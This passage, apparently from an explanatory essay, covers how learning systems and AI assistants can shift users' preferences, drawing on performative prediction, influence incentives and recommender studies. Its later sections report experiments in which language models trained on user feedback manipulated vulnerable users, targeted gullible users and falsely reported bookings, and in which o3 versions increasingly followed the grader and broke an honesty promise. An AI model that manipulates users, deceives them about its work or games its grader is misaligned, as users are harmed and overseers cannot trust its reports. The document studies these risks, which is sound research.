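Low regret doesn't prevent steering either. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, ran a contest to get people to favour one of two options. The task resembled Dezfouli and colleagues' game with two squares, with 100 choices and again 25 rewards per option. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered an algorithm that placed rewards on the target in a regular pattern and broke the pattern whenever the person tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time. On average, those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards and the rest earned 24.6. Always choosing the same option would have earned 25, so by the standard measure even the second group had almost no regret.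 Since the two options offered equal rewards, people lost very little by favouring one, as in Hartline's example of a nearly indifferent follower.

The matrix-game strategy works against any mean-based learner, but tactics that work on people seem more specific. Besides the adversary trained on human data for the two-squares task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained one against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Each adversary got simulated learners of the kind it was trained against to choose the target over 73% of the time. When the adversaries swapped learners, the figures fell to 55.2% for the one trained on human data and 58.1% for the one trained against Q-learning. A planner would therefore need a good model of how people learn, as well as knowledge of their payoffs.

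### Delayed effects and changing preferences

The theorems are about the long run, and their guarantees can be weak over short periods. For a common no-regret algorithm with three actions, the bound Hartline gives allows an average regret of 21% of the payoff range after 100 rounds, which is almost two years of weekly adjustments.

The basic theory also assumes that the learner sees each round's payoff straight away, and that a choice has no effect on later payoffs. If Ruth lets the assistant write everything, she saves time today but may write less well next year. *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* describes experiments in which people learned less from delayed rewards than from immediate ones. An assistant whose benefits come well before its drawbacks could therefore gain more from its users than these theorems suggest.

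Finally, all of these results assume that the learner's preferences stay the same, so they limit how far a planner can steer behaviour but not what it could gain by changing those preferences. If Ruth comes to prefer long messages after a year with the assistant, she may have no regret by her new preferences but a great deal by her old ones, and the theorems don't determine which should count.

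## Can an assistant change people without aiming to?

Now suppose that Ruth's preferences can change, depending partly on what the assistant gives her, and that the assistant's only objective is to predict what she likes. This objective doesn't favour one taste over another, but her taste can still change because each prediction determines which drafts she reads next.

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning a general way to describe such cases. Ordinary learning theory assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution D, which specifies how often each kind of example occurs. The paper replaces D with D(θ), where θ stands for the numbers that define the deployed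 model, so the distribution of examples depends on which model the developer deploys.

D(θ) doesn't distinguish changed behaviour from changed preferences. When drivers crowd onto the road a navigation app recommends, their behaviour changes, but they still want to get home quickly. The theory also covers cases where preferences change, but it doesn't show that this happens.

### A taste that depends on the drafts

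Suppose the assistant puts θ lines of pleasantries in each message, and the number Ruth prefers settles at 1 + 0.5θ. (The numbers are invented.) If the assistant wrote none, she would prefer one line.

Suppose the developer fits the assistant to that taste once and then freezes it. It writes one line per message, Ruth gets used to this, and her taste moves to 1.5 lines. The assistant has changed her taste by half a line, so its prediction is now wrong by that amount.

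If the developer refits the assistant instead, it writes 1.5 lines and her taste moves to 1.75. The next refit moves her taste to 1.875. Each refit halves the distance to 2, where the process stops because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The assistant then predicts her taste perfectly, and her taste is twice what it would have been without any pleasantries from the assistant.

A model like this is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss of model θ on example Z, then θ_PS is stable when

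θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

Retraining a stable model gives the same model back.

This only just counts as steering by the definition used here. The objective is a low prediction error, and the error falls as Ruth's taste approaches 2. But the objective doesn't favour long pleasantries as such. If Ruth tired of them, so that her taste settled at 1 − 0.5θ, the same procedure would end at two thirds of a line, also with no error. The direction of the change depends on how she responds, which the developer may know nothing about.

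### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if three conditions hold. First, the data must have limited sensitivity to the model, so that if two models differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. (Differences in data are measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.) Second, the loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at most β times as fast as the model or the data. Third, the loss must be strongly convex, meaning that its slope rises at a rate of at least γ as the model's parameters change, which gives the loss a single minimum.

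If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Since the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of change in the model, moving the model by at most βεd/γ cancels that change. After one round of retraining, the two models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. When this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point. The taste example uses squared error, for which β and γ are both 2. Since ε is 0.5, the factor is also 0.5, which is why each refit halved the distance.

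Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. If Ruth's taste moved to 1 + 1.2θ, every refit would raise it by more than the last, at least until something outside the model stopped it. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0, like a navigation app that keeps sending everyone to whichever road was empty last time.

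Today's assistants don't meet the convexity condition, because a neural network's loss can have many separate minima in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by defining people's response in terms of the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, since a user like Ruth reacts to drafts. As Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) remark in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, few people other than data scientists would react to a model's particular parameters.

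### A stable model may not be the optimal one

A stable model fits the people it has produced, but another model might have a lower error once we count its own effect on people. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it minimises

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here the same θ determines both the predictions and the data. In the taste example, the optimal model is also at 2, because the error there is zero, the lowest possible.

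They show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. To apply this to an assistant, suppose 70% of a group of users would accept a suggestion if the model predicted 50% acceptance. For every ten percentage points the prediction rises above 50%, the share who accept rises by two points.

| Model | Predicted share | Share who accept | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
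| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates the share by nearly seven points and still has the lower error. The overstatement leads slightly more people to accept, which makes the group more uniform and each person's choice easier to predict.

In strategic classification, where people adapt to a decision rule, Perdomo and colleagues show that the optimal model is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the decision-maker as leader. Plain retraining isn't designed to find that model. Like the updates of the gradient-following player in the quadratic game, each retraining step uses the latest data without accounting for its effect on the next data. Stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly, since the distance between them is at most proportional to ε. But finding an optimal model takes more knowledge. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg,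 Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the data that the model produces. To check that it is optimal, they would need to know how people would respond to every alternative.

### What a faster assistant changes

So far Ruth has adapted fully between refits. Suppose instead that each week her taste moves only a tenth of the way towards 1 + 0.5θ. Her taste and the assistant both start at one line.

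| How often the developer refits | Her taste after 26 weeks | After one year | After two years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Once a year | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Every 13 weeks | 1.61 | 1.85 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Every week | 1.74 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A faster assistant gets her to two lines sooner, but no further. Refitting more than once a week also gains little. If her taste moved smoothly at the same pace, an assistant that refitted continuously would have brought her to 1.75 after 26 weeks instead of 1.74, because by then her own pace limits the process.

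The theorems are consistent with this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a model that takes one small step per round reaches the same stable point as one that refits fully each round, under a somewhat stricter limit on sensitivity. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) study populations with memory, whose next data depend on their current state as well as on the model. They prove that a developer can reach an equilibrium either by retraining every round or by waiting until people have nearly settled before each retraining.

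In their simulation of loan applicants, three groups learned about each new model at different times. When the bank retrained every round, the process took less time overall than when it waited, but often needed more retrainings. Over the first ten rounds, the group that reacted first got 2.37% more favourable predictions than the group that reacted last when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. The difference disappeared later.

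Memory also makes runaway change more likely. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current outcome and θ is the model. If ε is 0.6, a one-unit change in the model immediately changes the outcome by 0.6, and retraining would settle if there were no memory. But part of each effect carries over to the next round, so the long-run effect is 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 and retraining never settles. A developer that measured only people's first reactions would therefore underestimate its influence. Brown and colleagues rule out runaway change by requiring ε(1 + β/γ) to be below 1. This condition is stricter than necessary, since Ruth's weekly adjustment in the table violates it and still settles.

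### When speed decides where people end up

Speed can matter more when there are several stable points. In *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021) describe an event whose probability rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the predicted probability rises from 0 to 1. Predictions of 0 and 1 are both stable because each brings about the outcome it predicts. With their curve, a learner that adjusts gradually moves to 0 if it starts below about 0.23 and to 1 if it starts above that. They compare such outcomes to echo chambers.

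Dong and colleagues vary the starting point, not the speed, but a small example shows how speed could matter. Suppose Ruth's preferred message length moves towards two lines while the assistant's drafts are shorter than five lines, and towards eight while they are longer. Each week it moves a tenth of the remaining distance. Both two and eight lines are stable preferences. Ruth starts at four lines, and the assistant starts at eight because its developer trained it on other people.

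If the developer refits the assistant every two weeks, the user's preferred draft length is 4.76 lines at the first refit. The drafts are then under five lines, so her preferred length stops rising and falls toward two. If the developer refits every three weeks, her preferred length is 5.08 lines at the first refit, and it keeps rising to eight.

The quicker assistant moves to Ruth's side of the dividing line before she crosses to the other. The slower one brings her to its own starting point, although its error would be zero at either end and nobody has studied how she responds. Its slowness works like a commitment, much as it did for the slowly evolving species. Neither assistant leaves her at four lines, so the quicker one still changes her, but it keeps her from ending up at its default.

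### Learning how people will settle

A developer can also make deliberate use of how slowly people adapt. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) describes trials like those of Zrnic and colleagues' proactive decision-maker, in which the developer waits for people to adapt before judging each version. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a single optimal point, this method finds the optimal model, not just a stable one. If Ruth covers a tenth of the remaining distance each week, she needs 29 weeks to make 95% of her adjustment, so each trial would take more than half a year.

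Ray and colleagues tested their method in a simulation based on SFpark, a real pilot project that varied the price of street parking to keep occupancy near a target. Taking drivers' gradual response into account lowered the expected cost for both the institution and drivers, and parking rates fell overall, so the people being led can gain too.

Izzo and colleagues avoid most of the waiting by estimating the long-run effect from short-run measurements. In the taste example, one extra line of pleasantries raises Ruth's taste by 0.05 the following week, and nine tenths of any change carries over from each week to the next, so the long-run effect is 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. A developer that can measure these two numbers over a few weeks can work out what Ruth would want after a year.

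Small errors can change the result a lot. If the developer estimated the carry-over at 0.92 instead of 0.9, the calculated long-run effect would be 0.625. The method also needs at least twice as many recent rounds as there are parameters to estimate, so it works best when people respond to something simple, such as a single score. Still, a developer with a good estimate can lead without being slow, as LOLA does.

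Both methods include the model's influence on people in its score, so any change they produce in people is no longer a by-product of prediction, as it would be with plain retraining.

### More than one assistant

Ruth may use one assistant for email and another for documents. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) studies settings like this, where several institutions deploy models and the population reacts to all of them.

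Suppose Ruth's taste settles at 1 + 0.25θ₁ + 0.25θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers of lines of pleasantries that the two assistants write. Either assistant alone would take her to 1.33 lines, but together they take her to 2. If each had an influence of 0.6 instead of 0.25, either alone would take her to 2.5 lines, but together they would push her taste up without limit. Each assistant's data contain the other's influence, and a developer that mistook that influence for Ruth's own taste would underestimate how far the two assistants together had moved her.

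### Does the original taste survive?

When models influence people strongly, one might expect retraining to lose track of what people originally liked. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives conditions under which it does not. The average outcome in this model is

αf*(x) + βh(x),

where h is the deployed prediction and β (no longer the smoothness constant) is its influence. The stable signal f* is the part of the outcome that no model affects, such as the quality of a video, and α is its strength. If f_t is the prediction after t rounds, retraining on squared error gives

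f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t)/(1 + δ),

where δ is a penalty on large predictions. This converges whenever β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the end point is αf*/(1 + δ − β). The taste example is the case where αf* is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 0, which gives 2.

A large enough penalty therefore controls any positive influence. If only the ranking of options matters, the developer can instead rescale the model to a standard size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions then become proportional to the stable signal, unless they start exactly opposite to it. For example, if a platform's display order accounts for 90% of clicks and item quality for 10%, retraining this way eventually ranks the items by quality.

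If an assistant influences all of a user's preferences equally, it can change their strength but not their order. Suppose Ruth's own taste is 1 for greetings and 0.8 for sign-offs. If the assistant's influence is 0.5 on both, they end at 2 and 1.6. Both have doubled, and greetings still come first. But if the influence is 0.2 on greetings and 0.5 on sign-offs, they end at 1.25 and 1.6, and the order is reversed. Hardt's paper covers uneven influence too, and in that case the end point need not line up with the stable signal. An assistant could easily have uneven influence, for example if Ruth has firm views about greetings and has never thought about sign-offs.

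Hardt also shows that a developer could recover a user's original taste from its own records. Suppose three successive models predict 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for Ruth. The second change is half the first, so the assistant's influence is 0.5. Without the assistant's pleasantries, her taste would have been 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The calculation works only if her own taste and the assistant's influence stay constant throughout.

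All of these results assume that part of the outcome never changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a user's preferences can change completely. In each round, a model produces candidates, users select those closest to their preferences, and the developer retrains the model on the selections. Users' preferences then move a fixed share of the way towards the new model's average output.

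If the developer trains only on these selections, any kind of output can be an end point, where the model produces nothing else and users' preferences match it. Wei and colleagues prove that a kind of output becomes the end point if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences, and if no other kind has the same features. If the developer mixes in enough reference data (a fixed set of real examples), there is only one end point, wherever the model and users start.

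At the sharpness of choice used in their experiments, Wei and colleagues' proof guarantees a single end point only if users' selections make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data, with reference data making up the rest. The experiments needed far less reference data to keep the output balanced. Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds on the selections of simulated users. When the users began by preferring airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95%, and when they began by preferring cats, cats came to dominate. When 90% of the training data were reference data, in this case real images spread evenly over ten classes, the output stayed close to even whichever class the users began by preferring.

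These experiments provide little evidence about changing preferences. The simulated users started out wanting only airplanes or only cats, and their preferences moved just 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. After 20 rounds, their original preferences still made up 82% of their current ones, and the model had moved much further towards the users than they had towards it. Changing the 1% rate mainly affected how fast preferences drifted, and the lock-in still occurred.

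More worryingly, the equations imply that at any end point, users' preferences equal the average of what the AI model produces, because the equations give users no lasting taste of their own. If most of the training data is reference data, users end up wanting roughly what the developer chose to include. Wei and colleagues use this to protect variety, proposing a way to choose reference data that keeps rare kinds of content above a set share. In one test it kept four classes of image above 8% each, at about a third less cost than an evenly spread reference set that also met the target. A developer with other aims could choose reference data that moves users' preferences toward what the developer wants.

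The two papers disagree mainly about people. If Ruth has a lasting taste of her own, retraining amplifies it; otherwise she ends up wherever the starting point or the developer's data lead. Real people probably fall in between, with firmer tastes on some matters than on others, but neither paper tested this on anyone.

### Is the new taste worse?

The theory also assumes that people respond according to a fixed rule. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that such a rule exists, let alone how sensitive it is. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes this assumption more than most papers do, by letting the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models.

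But even if a developer knew exactly how Ruth responds, it wouldn't know whether her new taste is worse for her. By her current taste, the assistant that keeps refitting is perfect, while the frozen one writes half a line too little. By her original taste, the frozen one is perfect, and the other writes a line too many. The loss function uses her current taste because that is the taste recorded in the data. The assistant's data could look the same whether she discovered that her team likes warmer messages or just got used to padding. Performative power, a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour, would show the size of the change but not whether it was good for her.

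High accuracy can even be a bad sign. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. When the first predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. When the second predicts that a patient will have to return to hospital, staff may prevent this by arranging extra care, which makes the prediction wrong. Judged by accuracy alone, the first model looks better.

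Fybish and Susnjak also describe two opposing views of such influence, which they take from Khosrowi. On one view, influence can be good, and designers may use it to bring about better outcomes. On the other, designers should predict people's reactions and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape models in ways that undermine the models' credibility, and the second may give up real benefits. For Ruth's pleasantries, the developer would have to look beyond prediction error, for example at how her team responds to the longer messages.

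## When does training reward an assistant for changing what people want?

Suppose the developer stops training Ruth's assistant to predict her taste and instead trains it to earn as many good ratings from her as it can over the next year. Some tastes are easier to please than others. Ruth likes short messages that suit whichever colleague she is writing to, and the assistant often gets them wrong. If she came to like long messages with a standard structure, it could please her almost every time. The assistant might then earn the most good ratings by changing what she likes, even though nobody at the developer asked for that.

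### A reward function that can change

Researchers usually describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function is fixed, which is awkward if the person doing the scoring can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore define a Dynamic Reward MDP, which consists of

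⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of conditions the person can be in, and R_θ is the score the person would give each step in condition θ. The transition function T gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ, so an action can change how the person would score later actions.

A person's θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn from people's feedback rarely separate them. A change in θ may therefore be only a new false belief, such as Ruth overestimating her readers' patience, rather than a change in preferences.

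Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing each policy with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the course θ takes, or the probabilities of the courses it could take, relative to inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

This definition is broad enough to include side effects. Even the drift in Ruth's taste for pleasantries counts, because the model with the lowest prediction error is one that changes her taste. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made the definition broad because side effects can harm people too.

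### When influence pays

In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. Bob rates the two actions differently depending on whether he is a conspiracy theorist at the time.

| | Recommender does nothing | Recommender shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | 10 | −100 |
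| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the objective is to maximise the total score, with each step scored by Bob as he is at that step. Systems that use reinforcement learning to collect clicks have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. If the recommender influences Bob, the first step scores −100 and each later step scores 100. If it does nothing, each step scores 10. Influencing him gives a lower total over two steps (0 compared with 20), but a higher total over any longer horizon, such as three steps (100 compared with 30) or ten (800 compared with 100).

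Before his conversion, Bob would have scored those three steps of conspiracy theories at −300. The converted Bob would give −300 to three steps of nothing, so no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a fitness app and a tired user who doesn't want to be nudged to exercise but is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would judge the two cases differently, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which kind of influence is acceptable.

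The break-even point has a simple general form. Suppose that changing a person takes k steps and costs c in total, compared with leaving her alone, and that each later step then earns g more. Over a horizon of H steps, influence pays if

H > k + c/g.

For Bob, k is 1, c is 110 and g is 90, so H must exceed 2.2. Suppose the assistant loses one point of approval a week during the 26 weeks it takes to change Ruth's taste, then gains one point a week. Influencing her increases total approval only if the horizon is longer than a year. If her taste could change in four weeks at the same weekly loss, any horizon over eight weeks would be enough. So influencing a user who changes quickly is worthwhile at shorter horizons. The assistant's own speed matters here only if it reduces k, which it can't do when Ruth's pace limits the process.

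Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines for a finite Dynamic Reward MDP with two reward functions, no randomness in its transitions, and a change that nobody can undo. If some policy earns a higher average score per step after the change than any policy could earn without it, then maximising the total creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. The cost of changing the person is paid once, while the gain keeps growing. (Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the reasoning is the same.)

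If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score the first step far below −100. A score of −1,000 would raise the break-even point from three steps to 13. But the converted Bob could exaggerate too, and Carroll and colleagues note that the two would keep exaggerating to outdo each other. A company that maximises clicks adds up the scores of a person's earlier and later selves, although Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether such scores can be compared at all, or added up over time.

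### Why a short horizon isn't safe either

An obvious remedy is to make the system myopic, so that it counts only the next step. A myopic recommender would not influence Bob unless he was already a conspiracy theorist, in which case it would keep him one.

Clickbait shows how a short horizon can itself cause harm. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news at first, but the user then loses faith in the recommendations. As an invented illustration, suppose a trusting user gives ordinary news a score of 5 and clickbait 8, while a disillusioned user gives everything 1. A myopic system, which counts only the current step, chooses clickbait because 8 is more than 5. Over ten steps it earns 17, while ordinary news would have earned 50. A system that counted all ten steps would show ordinary news for the first nine. It would still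 choose clickbait at the last step, because losing the user's trust could no longer lower its score, much as the machine in Dezfouli and colleagues' money game returned nothing in the final round. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A longer horizon lets a system learn kinds of influence that take many steps, and gives it more time to make up any reward it loses along the way. It also counts delayed harm, as long as the harm eventually affects the reward. If flattery made Ruth a worse judge of her own writing and she never noticed, the harm wouldn't lower the reward at any horizon. An assistant with a short horizon might flatter her because she accepts flattering drafts today, while one with a long horizon might spend months making her easier to please. Which risk is greater depends on the product, and Carroll and colleagues conclude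 that no horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence users. They also compare eight possible objectives, which is relevant to designing an assistant that doesn't steer its users.

### Incentives that an outer loop can uncover

A developer can choose a myopic objective and still get a system that acts as if it planned ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can raise their scores by changing the data they will meet later. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden from that learner. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

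In one test, a program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Its objective counted only the current round, so defecting was the best choice, and with a standard training method it almost always defected.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs trained this way often cooperated, especially in large populations. Each copy's own objective still covered a single round, but copies that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores when the outer loop compared them. Cooperation appeared even when the loop compared copies after every round, probably because a copy that is cooperating now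 was likely also cooperating in the previous round and is collecting the benefit.

Choosing between product versions is a similar outer loop. Ruth's assistant might learn only from her immediate reactions, while its developer chooses between versions by their ratings after three months. That choice would favour any version that happened to make its users easier to please, even though no version's objective covered anything beyond the next reply.

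Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing a user an article always increased her interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much its top articles interested them. The recommender was trained to predict clicks accurately. With population-based training, accuracy rose and the mix of users shifted faster than without it, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Average tastes can therefore change because people change or because some leave, and a developer who looked only at the average could mistake one for the other.

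This simulation had some drift built in, and the outer loop increased it only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones shifted their users less with the outer loop than without it. Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating programs through copies of their surroundings, so that no program benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news service.

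### Simulated recommenders that changed their users

Some of the researchers behind the Dynamic Reward MDP had earlier compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). Its simulated users shifted their preferences towards whatever was convenient, given what they expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain tastes also made more predictable choices, so they were easier to engage.

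The table shows the total engagement for each recommender. It also shows how the same recommendations would have scored under users' initial preferences, and under the preferences users would have developed after seeing random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
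| Long horizon with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. It shifted most users toward one narrow range of preferences. The myopic recommender shifted them the same way, though less strongly. Adding the penalty, which weighted all three columns equally during training, reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30% and kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

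Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change people's tastes, and that real settings may differ. The simulation shows what can happen when tastes are this easy to change, but it provides no evidence that real people's tastes change so easily.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), looks more closely at how a recommender would change what users want. They call user tampering learnable when a system could get more reward by influencing users' opinions. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. This test is narrower than the definition of an influence incentive because it excludes influence that doesn't affect what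 the system does.

In one simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own, a simplified version of an effect researchers have reported on social media. The recommender's only data were the articles it had shown and the user's clicks.

One user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore lost an average of 0.3 clicks. But if 15 left-wing articles followed, the recommender would recover this loss by raising her chance of clicking on each by just two percentage points.

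The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of a session identifying which side a user was on, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposite side, and the rest showing articles from the user's own side. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users, including some it had not been trained on, but gave centrists what they already liked. Its rule for responding to clicks was fixed during a session, and the influence came from the outer loop that had trained the rule.

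The polarising plan earned the recommender little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that recommended at random for a third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best so far. The crude rule earned similar rewards, yet the recommender learned the polarising plan every time they retrained it. They had chosen a training method that provably converges to the best policy, so it would find even a small advantage. The less exact methods that large companies use might miss one, or might find a larger one that this simple simulation doesn't contain.

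### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Those recommenders had only a few actions to choose from, whereas a language model can write anything. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round, this assistant talked to simulated users, another language model decided whether those users would give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers retrained the assistant on these ratings.

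The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users who were tempted by drugs, violence or theft talked to a therapy chatbot and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. In the second, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. In the third, users asked for advice about trying something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

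Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged the users' worst impulses, and the booking assistant reported bookings it hadn't made. In the advice conversations, the assistant left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and many more users went on to make it. Williams and colleagues saw similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also varied the share of therapy users who would. Even when that share was only 2%, the assistant learned to encourage drug use in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background details, such as a description implying that someone was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The assistant also learned to target users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

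Such a small group is enough when the assistant can tell those users from the rest, because the other users never see the harmful replies and so can't disapprove of them. If the assistant had to treat all users alike, training would reward a harmful reply only if the approval of each user who could be gamed outweighed the disapproval of 49 others. The same ability to tell users apart lets an assistant suit its tone to Ruth.

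Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to make the therapy chatbot safer, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. They also used a second language model to remove conversations it judged harmful. The four versions of this filter they tested often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking task, a filter stopped the assistant from lying about its bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

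Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users could be gamed, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer. The model's written reasoning was no more reliable as a warning, because the model nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

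These experiments are better evidence about behaviour and beliefs than about preferences. The booking assistant gave users a false belief or put them off a trip, and the advice changed what they did. But the therapy and political conversations ended after one reply, so the assistant was pleasing users as they already were. All the main results came from conversations one or two turns long. With horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. All the users were simulated, although the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's model flatter users suggests that real users' ratings can cause related problems.

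### An incentive in the objective or a tendency in the model

An influence incentive is a property of the training objective, so researchers can often identify it before training, but they have to measure a trained model's tendency to influence people. A model may never act on the incentive because its training was too weak to find the rewarded behaviour, as with Krueger and colleagues' less accurate recommenders.

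A tendency can also appear when the objective doesn't reward it. Krueger and colleagues trained some programs on the prisoner's dilemma using Q-learning with no outer loop. The objective counted only the current round, but in three of five runs the programs cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning had credited cooperation in the current round with benefits that came from cooperating in the previous one. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful habits learned in one kind of conversation often carried over to other kinds.

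More recent research has measured one such tendency in a much more capable model. Training relies on a grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that does whatever the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents claiming, for example, that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write in whichever style they think the grader likes, they are following the grader.

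Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly favored the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between users and a fictional EU law. Reinforcement learning apparently made the models more responsive to the grader in particular.

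The models also faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Some copies had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others had read the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
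| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

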